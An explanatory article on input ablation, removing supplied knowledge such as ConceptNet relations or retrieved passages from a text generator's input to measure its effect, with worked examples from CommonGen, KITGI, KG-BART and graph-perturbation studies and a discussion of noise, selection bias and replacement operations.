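# Removing knowledge from a language model's input to measure its effect on the output

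## Background: generating text from supplied knowledge

Input ablation tests whether the knowledge supplied to a text generator affects what it writes. Many generators receive facts along with their task, such as entries from a database of everyday knowledge or passages found by a search program. A researcher removes some of those facts from the input, runs the generator again and measures what the output has lost. In *Exploring the Influence of Relevant Knowledge for Natural Language Generation Interpretability*, Martínez-Murillo, Moreda and Lloret (2025) applied the method to one-sentence descriptions of everyday scenes. Their dataset is called KITGI.

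### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the input

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To produce a sentence, a program picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks an end marker. The result depends on the input text, the network's weights and any randomness in how the program picks tokens. The weights are numbers that are adjusted during training and stay fixed while the model generates text.

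A fact that shapes a language model's output must come from either its training or its input. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026) uses the term parametric knowledge for what a model acquires in training and stores in its weights, and contextual knowledge for what is supplied in the input. A model trained on thousands of sentences about dogs can write that a dog has a tail without being given that fact, but it can state the contents of a memo written yesterday only if the memo is in the input.

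*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) explains that a user must supply contextual knowledge again with every query, with computation growing with its length, while writing new knowledge into the weights takes a training run each time the knowledge changes. Supplied knowledge is easier to ablate because a researcher can delete a fact directly from the text, whereas the weights don't store it as a separate line. However, supplying a fact doesn't guarantee that it has any effect. Augenstein reports that models often don't use the context they receive, since it can conflict with what they learned in training.

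### Knowledge graphs and ConceptNet

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a labelled link between two nodes. In the knowledge graph ConceptNet, the nodes are ordinary words and phrases. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) represents each link as a triple of start node, relation type and end node, so "a dog has a tail" becomes (dog, HasA, tail). There are 36 core relation types, including IsA, UsedFor, CapableOf, AtLocation and the catch-all RelatedTo. Version 5.5 has over 21 million links between more than 8 million nodes. Most of the links come from Wiktionary, but much of the everyday knowledge comes from Open Mind Common Sense, a crowd-sourced collection of things everybody knows, and from online games that collect such knowledge from players.

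A node usually represents a word without separating its senses. For example, "lead" the metal and "lead" the verb share one node, so a program that looks up the word may get relations for a meaning irrelevant to the task.

### Three ways of supplying knowledge

The simplest way to give such relations to a generator is to write them as text and append them to the input. Martínez-Murillo and colleagues did this with the top five ConceptNet relations for each word in the task. This method requires no change to the network, and each relation remains a separate piece of text that is easy to delete. Li, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Lexically-constrained Text Generation through Commonsense Knowledge Extraction and Injection*, also wrote relations as text, turning (football, RelatedTo, sport) into "football related to sport", but then passed the phrases through a small additional network and mixed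 the result into an early layer of the language model. The gain was slight at best. On SPICE, which measures how well the scene in a generated sentence matches the scenes in human-written ones, the plain model scored 30.2 and the versions with injected relations scored between 29.5 and 30.6.

*KG-BART* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2020) uses a more elaborate arrangement, adding a separate graph encoder to BART, a pretrained text generator. Each concept has a numerical vector computed from ConceptNet's links, and extra layers combine these vectors with the model's representation of the input words. The part of the network that writes the sentence also receives neighbouring concepts from the graph, such as "snowy" for "mountain" when the other words are "ski" and "skier". Removing a single fact is harder with this design because each vector reflects many links, and deleting one link from the graph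 does not remove its influence from existing vectors.

Supplied knowledge can also consist of whole sentences or documents. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a retrieval system must add the documents it finds to the prompt, so the generator receives them as ordinary input. In *Retrieval Enhanced Model for Commonsense Generation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) added three retrieved sentences to each input of T5, another pretrained generator. Given the words trailer, shirt, side, sit and road, T5 alone produced "A man sits on the side of a trailer and a shirt." With the retrieved sentences added, it described a man sitting by a trailer on the road in "a white shirt and black pants", exactly the clothes described in one of the retrieved sentences.

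A knowledge element is a unit that a researcher can remove whole, whether a relation, a sentence or a document.

### The CommonGen task

The word list in that example comes from CommonGen, a task and dataset that Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2019) built to test commonsense in generated text. The program receives an unordered set of three to five common nouns and verbs, called concepts, and must write one grammatical sentence that describes an everyday scene and uses them all. Inflected forms count, so "A kid is dancing in a room" is acceptable for dance, kid and room. Researchers then score the sentence, chiefly on whether it is plausible and contains every concept.

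The dataset has 35,141 concept sets and 79,051 sentences. Lin and colleagues searched image and video captions for concepts that occur together and used the captions themselves as training sentences. For the development and test sets, they paid crowd workers to write new sentences. They split the data so that no two concepts from a test concept set appear together in the training data, so a model cannot succeed by repeating a familiar pairing.

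Models of the time usually wrote grammatical sentences but could get the relations between concepts wrong. Given dog, frisbee, catch and throw, they wrote of a dog throwing a frisbee. They seemed to lack knowledge of how the concepts relate, so researchers turned to the knowledge graph ConceptNet. But Lin and colleagues found that in about 60% of the five-concept test sets, ConceptNet has no direct link between any two of the concepts. Where direct links do exist, three quarters are of general types such as RelatedTo, Synonym and IsA, which give little indication of who does what to whom.

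How much help a model needs also depends on the model. In *Revisiting Compositional Generalization Capability of Large Language Models Considering Instruction Following Ability*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) gave 36 language models sets of four concepts from CommonGen, with no supplied knowledge. With a plain instruction, the smallest Llama model tested (1 billion parameters) included about 59% of the concepts on average, and the largest (405 billion) included about 96%. KITGI used T5-Large, a much older and smaller model than the largest Llama.

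### One input, with and without its relations

One item in KITGI has the concepts bike, music and ride. The table lists all the ConceptNet relations included with them in the input.

| bike | music | ride |
|---|---|---|
| HasPrerequisite a bike | HasProperty soothing | AtLocation a carnival |
| HasA two wheels | RelatedTo notes | RelatedTo car |
| Synonym motorcycle | HasProperty relaxing | RelatedTo action |
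| Synonym bicycle | RelatedTo melody | RelatedTo horse |
| UsedFor transport | RelatedTo art | Synonym depend on |

T5-Large generated "A man riding a bike to the music" from the three concepts alone, which Martínez-Murillo and colleagues marked as implausible. With the fifteen relations added, it generated "A man is riding his bike and listening to music", which they marked as plausible.

None of the fifteen relations mentions listening, so we can't conclude that they supplied the missing sense. Several are useless (a bike requires a bike), and "depend on" belongs to another meaning of "ride". Perhaps "melody" or "relaxing" caused the change, or perhaps any extra text would have. The item for dance, kid and room is easier to interpret. Adding the relations changed "a room" to "a living room", and one of them was (room, RelatedTo, living). That relation is the likely source of "living", but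 the sentence was already plausible without it. Comparing an input with its output can suggest which element mattered, but testing the suggestion requires removing that element.

### The method in four steps

1. Generate. Run the model on each task with all the supplied knowledge in the input. This is the full condition.
2. Remove. Delete or replace selected knowledge elements, which gives the filtered condition, or delete every one of them, which gives the no-knowledge condition.
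3. Generate again. Run the same model, with the same weights and settings, on the reduced input.
4. Compare. Score both sets of outputs in the same way and take the difference.

In symbols, let *x* be the task, *K* the set of supplied elements, *R* the elements removed, *f* the model and *m* the outcome measure. Then

effect of removing *R* = *m*(*f*(*x*, *K*)) − *m*(*f*(*x*, *K* without *R*)),

averaged over many tasks. Suppose raters find 80 of 100 sentences plausible in the full condition and 60 after the removal. The effect is then 20 percentage points.

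Supplied knowledge can make a language model perform worse. In *Knowledge Graph Fusion for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2022), adding facts from a knowledge graph lowered the overall scores of BERT, a language model for classifying text. Restricting which facts were added, which the paper calls "Knowledge Ablation", improved the scores marginally compared with adding all of them.

### Why a better score is not enough

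Comparing a system that uses supplied knowledge with one that doesn't is a quicker way to judge the knowledge, but other things usually differ between the two systems as well. Most papers on knowledge-fed generators rely more or less on this comparison and attribute the improvement to the knowledge. KG-BART scored 30.9 on BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human-written sentences, against 26.3 for plain BART. But KG-BART also had new layers and an extra round of pre-training, and when Liu and colleagues left out that pre-training, the score fell to 27.9, a loss of about two thirds of the lead. The pre-training itself drew on the knowledge graph, so the knowledge may still have caused the improvement, but the headline score cannot separate the effect of the facts from that of the training.

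Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) provide more direct evidence in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*. They used question-answering models that draw on ConceptNet, of a kind that had outperformed models without a graph. After training the models on the intact graph, they froze them and corrupted the graph by swapping relation types between links, rewiring links to unrelated concepts or deleting nearly all of them. They also trained a program to choose replacement relations that made as little sense as possible while keeping accuracy up. They could corrupt the graph extensively with little or no loss of accuracy. The graph may still have helped during training, but the meaning of its facts can have contributed very little when the models answered questions.

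Picking the right facts may also matter less than expected. *Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (2023) compares prompts with no triples to prompts with randomly chosen triples. The random triples raised the score of the language model OPT from 19.76 to 28.11 in its 2.7-billion-parameter version, but only from 26.83 to 28.36 in its 13-billion-parameter version. These triples were still about the entities in the questions, so some may have contained the answer by chance.

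### Origins in erasing words

Researchers were erasing parts of a network's input well before anyone tested knowledge-fed generators this way. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased one word at a time from film reviews and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability) that classifiers gave to the correct label, positive or negative. Words like "masterpiece" and "dreadful" had the largest effect. Erasing some words improved the decision. For example, the classifier did better on a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" when "bonehead" was erased. They applied the same procedure to hidden units and to single dimensions of the word vectors.

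In the same year, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME removes many random combinations of words from a text, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. Each word's weight in that model estimates its influence on the output. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

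In a classifier, the unit removed is a word, and the effect is measured as a change in the probability of a fixed label. In a generator, the unit is larger, a relation or a document, and the output is a new sentence, so someone has to judge whether it is worse than the sentence generated from the full input.

### Removing inputs, network parts and system components

"Ablation" also names two procedures that don't change the supplied knowledge. One disables part of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes how researchers alter an activation vector, a set of numbers inside the running network, to erase a concept such as "dog". If the erasure works, the model captions pictures of dogs wrongly but otherwise behaves as before. Deleting (dog, HasA, tail) from an input is a much milder intervention, because the model keeps everything it learned about dogs in training.

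The other procedure is the ordinary ablation study, common in machine-learning papers, in which engineers remove components of a system to see whether each was worth including. Liu and colleagues removed KG-BART's graph-based decoder layers, its attention mechanism for the graph and its pre-training in turn, and the score dropped every time. Each variant is a different system, and the one without pre-training also has different weights. An input ablation changes only the facts supplied to the system.

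## Which two outputs to compare

A researcher can measure the effect of supplied facts by comparing the output of a model given those facts with the output of the same model without them, another model that never had them, or a model retrained on fewer of them. These comparisons can give different results on the same data.

### The effect on one item and the average effect

An item is one task together with the knowledge supplied for it, such as a CommonGen concept set with its ConceptNet relations. If *Yᵢ*(full) and *Yᵢ*(ablated) are the scores for item *i* before and after the removal, the effect for that item is

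effect*ᵢ* = *Yᵢ*(full) − *Yᵢ*(ablated),

and the average effect is the mean of these differences over all the items. Everything except the supplied knowledge has to stay the same, including the weights and the decoding, which is the procedure that picks each token from the model's probabilities. If the decoding changes too, the difference includes the effect of that change.

Suppose a plausible sentence scores 1 and an implausible one 0. An item's effect is then 1 if the sentence is plausible only with the knowledge, −1 if it is plausible only without it, and 0 if the score is the same either way. The average effect is the share of items the knowledge helped minus the share it hurt. An average near zero can therefore mean that the knowledge changed no scores, or that it helped on 10% of the items and hurt on another 10%.

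### Why both outcomes are observable

The notation comes from the potential outcomes framework in statistics. In a medical study, for example, each patient has one potential outcome with the treatment and one without it. In most fields, a researcher can see only one of the two. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of a driver who chooses one route and never learns what the traffic was like on the other. The book describes causal inference as filling in the missing outcomes. Medical researchers work around the problem by assigning patients to groups at random and comparing the groups' average outcomes.

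With a language model, we can observe the output both with and without a piece of knowledge in the input. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) uses GPT to simulate survey respondents and includes current economic conditions in the prompt or leaves them out, so the same simulated respondent can answer with and without that information. A model with fixed weights starts each run from the same state. In contrast, Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that nobody can undo a medical treatment to get a fresh sample, and people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts.

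Input ablation is an experiment because the researcher changes the input and sees the output with and without the change for every item. Deleting a fact also shortens the text, so the edit may change more than intended, but any difference between the two outputs comes from the edit or from chance.

### Random variation in the output

Chance matters because programs often pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The same input can then give a plausible sentence on one run and nonsense on the next. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on question *i* as

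*sᵢ* = *xᵢ* + *εᵢ*,

where *xᵢ* is the average score the model would get over endless repeats and *εᵢ* is the luck of one particular run, which averages zero. The effect worth estimating is the difference between the two values of *x*. With a single run per condition, the estimate also contains two lots of luck.

Repeating the generation *K* times and averaging divides the variance from random generation by *K*. In Miller's example, answers are scored right or wrong, and the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Two answers per question instead of one cut the variance of the overall score by a third, and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions happen to be in the test, and only adding questions reduces that.

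Subtracting item by item also helps, since an item that is hard in one condition tends to be hard in the other. According to Wang, if two models score around 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, their overall scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4. These figures are typical for pairs of different models. Two inputs to the same model are probably more alike, so an ablation should gain at least as much.

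A researcher can also use the same random numbers in both conditions. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did this to compare models in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. Sharing the numbers leaves the expected difference in the models' scores unchanged, but lowers its variance when the models tend to succeed and fail together. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies the idea to a changed input. Its sampler adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. The program stores these numbers and reuses them after the input changes. In an ablation, this would stop a sentence from changing merely because the second run drew different numbers.

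Running the full condition twice and subtracting one result from the other shows how much difference chance alone can produce. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model, where the true effect is zero. If the two full runs differ by 5 points, a 6-point difference after removing knowledge is weak evidence that the removal had an effect.

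Greedy decoding avoids sampling by picking the most probable token at every step, but it measures something slightly different. Miller advises against using it to reduce noise and gives an example with true-or-false questions, on which the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and 1. The average score is 67% with sampling but 75% with greedy decoding, because the model then gets every question right on which its probability exceeds one half. In an ablation, greedy decoding would show no effect if the removal lowered the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, but the answer would change if the probability fell from 0.51 to 0.49.

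Greedy output can also vary between runs of the same prompt. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), 1,000 greedy runs of a large Qwen model on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" gave 80 different texts. All 1,000 runs matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". They differed because the number of requests the server handled together varied, which changed the order in which the hardware added rounded numbers and so changed the totals slightly. With software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar case with a smaller Qwen model, whose greedy output changed at token 58 when the server ran eight copies of the prompt together, though batches of 32 and 128 made no difference. A CommonGen sentence is much shorter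 than 58 tokens, so the problem is probably minor there. It matters more for long answers, where one early change can alter everything after it.

### Three comparisons

Even with chance under control, "with knowledge minus without knowledge" can refer to three different experiments.

| Comparison | Knowledge in training | Knowledge at test time | What the difference contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal at inference | Full for both outputs | Full against reduced | The trained model's use of the facts, and any harm from an unfamiliar input |
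| Separately trained baseline | Full against none | Full against none | Use of the facts, their influence on training, any extra network layers, and luck in training |
| Retraining on reduced knowledge | Full against reduced | Full against reduced | What the missing facts add once the model has adapted to their absence, and luck in training |

Only removal at inference keeps the weights fixed, as the definition above requires. In that case, the model was trained with the knowledge in its input and may rely on it. The separately trained baseline learned without that knowledge, and the retrained model has had time to adapt to a worse version of it. We wouldn't expect the three to perform equally well.

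An engineer deciding whether to build a knowledge graph into a new system needs a comparison with a model trained without the graph, since that is what they would otherwise build. Someone asking why an existing system wrote a particular sentence needs to remove the knowledge at inference. Retraining without the knowledge shows whether it was replaceable, but can't explain the original model's output because it produces a different model. The two comparisons are mostly the same for a general-purpose model that gets its facts only through the prompt, with no special training on them, since it uses the same weights with and without the facts.

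Papers don't always make clear which comparison they ran. Martínez-Murillo and colleagues write in their abstract that they regenerated the KITGI sentences after removing relations, but in their outline of the method, they retrain the model first.

### When the comparisons disagree

Raman and colleagues, who corrupted the graphs of models they had already trained, provide results for both the separately trained baseline and removal at inference. They used two kinds of question-answering model. The relation network (RN) combines paths that link concepts in the question to concepts in the answer, while MHGRN works with individual nodes and their neighbours. Both read the text of the question with BERT. The researchers damaged every link in the graph, using one of five methods:

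- Relation swapping picks two links at random and exchanges their relation types.
- Relation replacement gives a link the relation type that a scoring program rates least plausible for its two concepts.
- Edge rewiring moves one end of a link to a concept that was not a neighbour.
- Edge deletion removes links until only 10 are left in the whole graph.
- Learned replacement uses reinforcement learning to find implausible relation types that keep accuracy high.

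They also tried three noisy baselines, which corrupt the model's numerical representation of the graph but not the graph itself. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CommonsenseQA, whose questions come from ConceptNet, and OpenBookQA, which has elementary science questions.

| Condition | CommonsenseQA, RN | CommonsenseQA, MHGRN | OpenBookQA, RN | OpenBookQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
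| Separate model without a graph | 53.4 | 53.4 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Original graph | 56.9 | 57.2 | 66.8 | 68.0 |
| Relation swapping | 53.4 | 53.4 | 67.0 | 67.3 |
| Relation replacement | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Edge rewiring | 53.4 | 52.2 | 66.6 | 67.0 |
| Edge deletion | 52.2 | 51.0 | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Learned replacement | 55.2 | 55.5 | 67.3 | 67.7 |
| Graph summary set to zero | 53.1 | 54.0 | 64.8 | 66.4 |
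| Graph summary set to random numbers | 52.6 | 52.5 | 64.8 | 65.9 |
| Random concept and relation vectors | 53.0 | 54.0 | 64.5 | 64.9 |

On OpenBookQA, the relation network scores 4.8 points higher than the model without a graph, but its score doesn't drop when almost the entire graph is removed. Researchers would conclude that the facts add 4.8 points if they ran only the first comparison, and nothing if they ran only the second. Both measurements could be correct, since the gain may come from training with a graph or from the additional layers. The gain is also uncertain because OpenBookQA has only 500 test questions, so the difference between the two overall scores has a standard error of about 3 points.

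CommonsenseQA gives the opposite result. The graph adds 3.5 points over the separate model, which never had a graph, but deleting it from the trained model lowers the score by 4.7 points, to slightly below the separate model's. All four simple kinds of damage eliminated the gain, and only the learned replacement kept about half of it. The claim that these models tolerate a corrupted graph thus holds much better for OpenBookQA. With MHGRN on CommonsenseQA, relation replacement had eliminated the gain by the time it had altered 60% of the links. The results may differ because CommonsenseQA's questions come from ConceptNet, so the graph is more likely to contain the link needed to answer them.

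Removing knowledge from a trained system can lower its score by much more than the knowledge had raised it. Raman and colleagues ran the same tests on two recommendation systems, scoring them by AUC, the chance (as a percentage) that the system ranks an item the user liked above one the user didn't. On the music dataset Last.FM, a system called RippleNet scored 56.2 with its graph, against 50.8 for a system without one. After edge deletion, RippleNet fell to 46.0. The graph's measured effect was therefore 5.5 points compared with the system that had no graph, and 10.2 points compared with RippleNet after edge deletion. Presumably the trained system had come to depend on having a graph, and an almost empty one distorted its rankings.

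On OpenBookQA, the damaged graphs score higher than the noisy baselines, which Raman and colleagues take as evidence that the damaged graphs still held useful information. But it is hard to see how ten links could help with 500 questions.

A more likely explanation is that an empty graph is an ordinary input for these networks, while a row of zeros or random numbers in place of the graph summary is unlike anything they processed during training.

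They also tested whether people could follow the graph paths to which MHGRN gave the most weight. Three people rated the paths from 0 to 1 for readability and for usefulness in answering the question, using samples of 30 correctly answered questions. On CommonsenseQA, average readability was 0.36 with the original graph and 0.35 after learned replacement, while average usefulness was 0.08 and 0.12. On OpenBookQA, readability fell from 0.36 to 0.20 and usefulness from 0.11 to 0.10. Agreement between the raters was low (Fleiss' kappa was 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so small differences between these averages mean little. The low ratings for the original graph are more informative, because they suggest that MHGRN can answer correctly while giving a lot of weight to a path that makes no sense to a reader.

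### SalKG: scoring the whole graph and its parts

*SALKG* (Chan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) used two of these comparisons to teach question-answering models when to use a knowledge graph and which parts of it to use.

Their coarse score measures the value of the whole graph for one answer choice. It is the probability that a model with the graph gives to that choice, minus the probability that a separately trained model without a graph gives to it. For wrong choices they reverse the sign, so a positive score always means that the graph moved the prediction towards the right answer. Their fine score measures the value of one node or path. It is a leave-one-out score, the change in the same model's probability when they remove that node or path from the graph, again with the sign reversed for wrong choices.

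Chan and colleagues also tried getting the coarse score from a single model, by replacing its summary of the graph with zeros. They argue that the zeros contain no information about how to answer without a graph, whereas a model trained on text alone has learned to do so. In their tests on CommonsenseQA, a system trained on the two-model scores reached 59.5% with MHGRN and 60.7% with another graph model, PathGen. With scores from the zeroed graph summary, it reached 57.6% and 56.3%. This is a good reason to use two models when the purpose is to choose between their answers. However, the two-model coarse score has the same weakness as any separately trained baseline when it is used to measure what the facts did inside one model.

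Accuracy can vary considerably by chance between training runs. With RoBERTa, a stronger text model than BERT, the relation network averaged 66.8% on OpenBookQA with the graph and 68.7% without it. The standard deviation over three training runs with the graph was 4.7 points, as large as the gain that Raman and colleagues found with BERT.

Chan and colleagues then trained models to predict the scores from the question and the graph, and to weight the graph accordingly. The best version improved on the strongest baseline by up to 2.8 points on CommonsenseQA, 1.9 on OpenBookQA and 1.7 on CODAH, a set of deliberately difficult sentence completions. The baselines included a plain average of the two models' predictions, so the gain exceeds the usual benefit of combining models. Versions trained on random scores did worse in all of these settings. Training on the fine scores alone usually lowered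 accuracy, from 68.4% to 51.5% with PathGen on OpenBookQA. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the assumption that the graph is always useful, which forces the model to pick out helpful parts even where there are none.

One of their experiments also illustrates a danger of retraining on reduced knowledge. They retrained MHGRN to use only the top-scoring 10% of nodes, and its accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 56.6% to 91.1%. But they had used the correct answers to compute the scores, so the choice of nodes could itself have revealed the answers. The increase is therefore little evidence of how much the facts in those nodes helped, and they presented the result only as an upper bound.

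### All items, or only those where knowledge helped

Chan and colleagues broke down the results by question for one pair of models. PathGen, which uses the graph, answered 56.65% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly, and BERT without it answered 55.44%. Both were right on 46.01% and both wrong on 33.92%. Only PathGen was right on 10.64% of the 1,241 test questions (132 gained), and only BERT on 9.43% (117 lost). The average effect is 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.3 by Miller's paired formula, so the effect could easily be zero.

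Suppose a researcher keeps only the 132 questions that PathGen alone got right. On those, the graph appears to raise accuracy from 0 to 100%. The models are the same, but this selection excludes the 117 questions on which the graph seemed to do harm.

Selecting items this way can make sense when the goal is to find out which facts produced an improvement. KITGI, for example, keeps only items whose sentence became plausible once the model had the relations. But the effect on such items shows only how much removal lowers the score where the knowledge had seemed to help, not how much the knowledge helps in general. The score on the selected items also starts at 100%, so changing the input can only lower it or leave it unchanged.

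### Regression to the mean

Choosing items by their scores also favors lucky ones. In Miller's notation, a high score *sᵢ* can come from a high *xᵢ* or from a lucky *εᵢ*, and the luck will not repeat. Items chosen for extreme results therefore tend to give less extreme ones next time (regression to the mean).

Suppose the supplied knowledge has no effect on 1,000 items, and the model writes a plausible sentence half the time with or without it. After one run in each condition, about 250 items will have an implausible sentence without the knowledge and a plausible one with it. A researcher keeps those 250, removes the knowledge and generates again. About 125 of the new sentences will be plausible. All 250 stored sentences generated with the knowledge are plausible, so removing it seems to lower the plausibility rate by 50 percentage points. If the researcher had also regenerated the sentences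 with the knowledge, about 125 of those would have been plausible too, and the apparent effect would have disappeared.

In a more realistic, mixed case, the model always succeeds with the knowledge and always fails without it on 200 of the 1,000 items, while the other 800 are still coin tosses. Selection now keeps all of the first 200 items and about 200 of the coin tosses.

| Items and outputs | Plausible with knowledge | Plausible without | Effect |
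|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 items, new outputs for both | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| The 400 selected items, new outputs for both | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| The 400 selected items, old outputs with knowledge | 100% | 25% | 75 points |

The average effect is 20 points, and the real effect on the selected items is 50 points. The remaining 25 points come from reusing the outputs from the selection step.

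Greedy decoding solves only part of the problem. The full input will now give the same sentence each time, but that sentence may be plausible because of how the input happened to be worded. Deleting even an irrelevant relation changes the wording, so the new sentence may not be plausible. Errors by human raters have a similar effect, since raters will have passed some of the selected sentences by mistake.

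Generating and rating new outputs for both conditions accounts for luck in sampling and rating. To account for accidents of wording, a researcher also needs a control that deletes random relations from the same selected items. Those items are just as likely to lose a lucky sentence under random deletion, so any further loss from deleting the relevant relations is better evidence that their content mattered.

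## How to remove knowledge, and what to put in its place

Removing a fact from an input leaves a gap, and the result can depend on how the researcher fills it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) compares 26 methods that explain a model by removing parts of its input. The methods differ in how they remove a part, which behaviour of the model they measure and how they summarise each part's influence. Most models need a value for every input, so the methods fill the gap with a value such as zero, an average or a random draw. A language model accepts text of varying length, so a researcher can also delete the fact without replacing it.

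Covert and colleagues count part of an input as removed only if the output no longer depends on it, so two inputs that differ only in that part must give the same output. Blurring a region of a photograph fails this test because large objects such as mountains stay visible. Replacing a fact with a deliberate falsehood also fails, strictly speaking, because the choice of falsehood depends on the fact it replaces.

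### Operations on a single relation

The KITGI input for bike, music and ride has fifteen relations, one of which is that a bike has two wheels. The table shows invented examples of what could replace that relation.

| Operation | Text in place of "bike HasA two wheels" | Length | Format | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | nothing | shorter | one relation fewer | gone |
| Placeholder | bike HasA (mask) (mask) | same | damaged | mostly gone |
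| Random relation | fish AtLocation the sea | same | intact | true but irrelevant |
| Noise | fep grolt ti wumsk | same | destroyed | none |
| False fact | bike HasA four legs | same | intact | false |
| Wrong sense | bike HasA fuel tank | same | intact | true of a motorcycle |

Deleting a fact shows what the model would write if the knowledge source had lacked it, which is usually the practical question. But deletion also shortens the input and shifts everything after the gap. If every training input had five relations per concept, an input with four is slightly different from what the model was trained on.

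A placeholder keeps the other words in position, but it may carry meaning for the model. T5, for example, learned in pre-training to fill gaps marked by special tokens. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids placeholders by changing the attention mask so that the model can't use the removed tokens when it generates the rest. This requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

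A random relation keeps the format and roughly the length, so any drop in performance should come from the change in content. Replacing the relation with noise tests whether the model needs real facts. A false fact, or a fact about the wrong sense of a word, tests whether the model follows what it is given. If the model is given the false relation that a bike has four legs and then writes about a four-legged bike, it almost certainly used the relation.

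Using two operations together can separate the value of the relevant facts from the value of having any facts there:

full − deleted = (full − random) + (random − deleted).

Suppose 80% of sentences are plausible with the full input, 72% with random relations and 60% with none. Deleting the relations lowers the rate by 20 points, but only 8 of those points depend on the relations being the right ones. Effects from different operations are therefore not comparable. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends comparing methods only under identical changes to the input.

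### Random facts and noise as knowledge

In *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested five systems that feed knowledge into a language model, replacing that knowledge with random facts or noise. K-BERT inserts relations as text, while ERNIE, LUKE, KnowBert and KeBioLM add numerical vectors that represent entities. Normally, a linking program finds the names in a text and looks up the matching entries in a knowledge base, which the paper calls aligned knowledge. Fu and colleagues replaced these entries with arbitrary ones in the same form in the random condition, and with random numbers in the noise condition.

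They applied each condition in both training and testing, on 12 datasets in all, and ran each experiment five times with different random seeds. The table gives average F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale of 0 to 100, except for KnowBert, where it gives accuracy.

| System and task | No knowledge | Aligned | Random | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, medical entity recognition | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
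| K-BERT, financial entity recognition | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 | 87.15 |
| KeBioLM, disease names | 84.7 | 87.96 | 88.57 | – |
| ERNIE, entity types (Open Entity) | 73.56 | 75.33 | 75.37 | 75.07 |
| ERNIE, relations (TACRED) | 66.00 | 63.79 | 63.73 | – |
| ERNIE, relations (FewRel) | 84.89 | 87.87 | 85.62 | – |
| LUKE, reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 90.9 | 92.34 | 92.39 | – |
| KnowBert, word senses (WiC) | – | 69.53 | 69.25 | – |

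K-BERT's lead over plain BERT on medical records is 1.5 points, and 1.39 of those remain when the relations have nothing to do with the text. On Open Entity, ERNIE does as well with random entities as with the right ones. Noise makes little difference either. (In the comparison with noise, the "random" rows for ERNIE and LUKE repeat the aligned figures from elsewhere in the paper, apparently by mistake, but the scores are so close that it hardly matters.)

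As with KG-BART, a lead over a model without knowledge is poor evidence that the facts caused it. The leads are also approximate, because Fu and colleagues took the no-knowledge scores from earlier papers. The LUKE row compares a system built on RoBERTa with BERT, a weaker model. ERNIE was also pre-trained with aligned knowledge, and the random condition did not change that pre-training, so facts may have contributed to its lead at that stage.

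The model is retrained in the random condition, so the scores show only that the right facts were replaceable. To test whether a trained model used those facts, Fu and colleagues swapped a trained ERNIE's aligned entities for random ones only at test time. Over 99.6% of its predictions on TACRED stayed the same, which is much stronger evidence that the trained model was not using the content.

FewRel is the exception, with scores 2.25 points higher for the right entities than for random ones. Fu and colleagues suspect leakage, meaning that the supplied knowledge may contain the answer. The task is to name the relation between two entities, and the labels match relations in Wikidata. The entity vectors are trained so that the difference between two vectors approximates the relation between their entities.

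Fu and colleagues suggest, as one of several possible explanations, that random facts help because they act like data augmentation, in which small disturbances to the training inputs stop a model from memorising them. With ERNIE on Open Entity, aligned facts, random facts and noise all narrowed the gap between training and validation loss.

They also tried simpler knowledge, labelling each entity with its type and a general concept, so that "Grumpy Cat" came with "cat" and "animal". The right labels beat random ones by 3.91 points on FewRel, but only by 0.38 on Open Entity. On TACRED the gap was 5.5 points, though the score with random labels varied by 8.84 points between runs. In a test with ChatGPT on 50 TACRED texts, adding ordinary Wikidata triples left the number of correct answers at 44, and concept labels raised it to 46, a difference too small to mean much.

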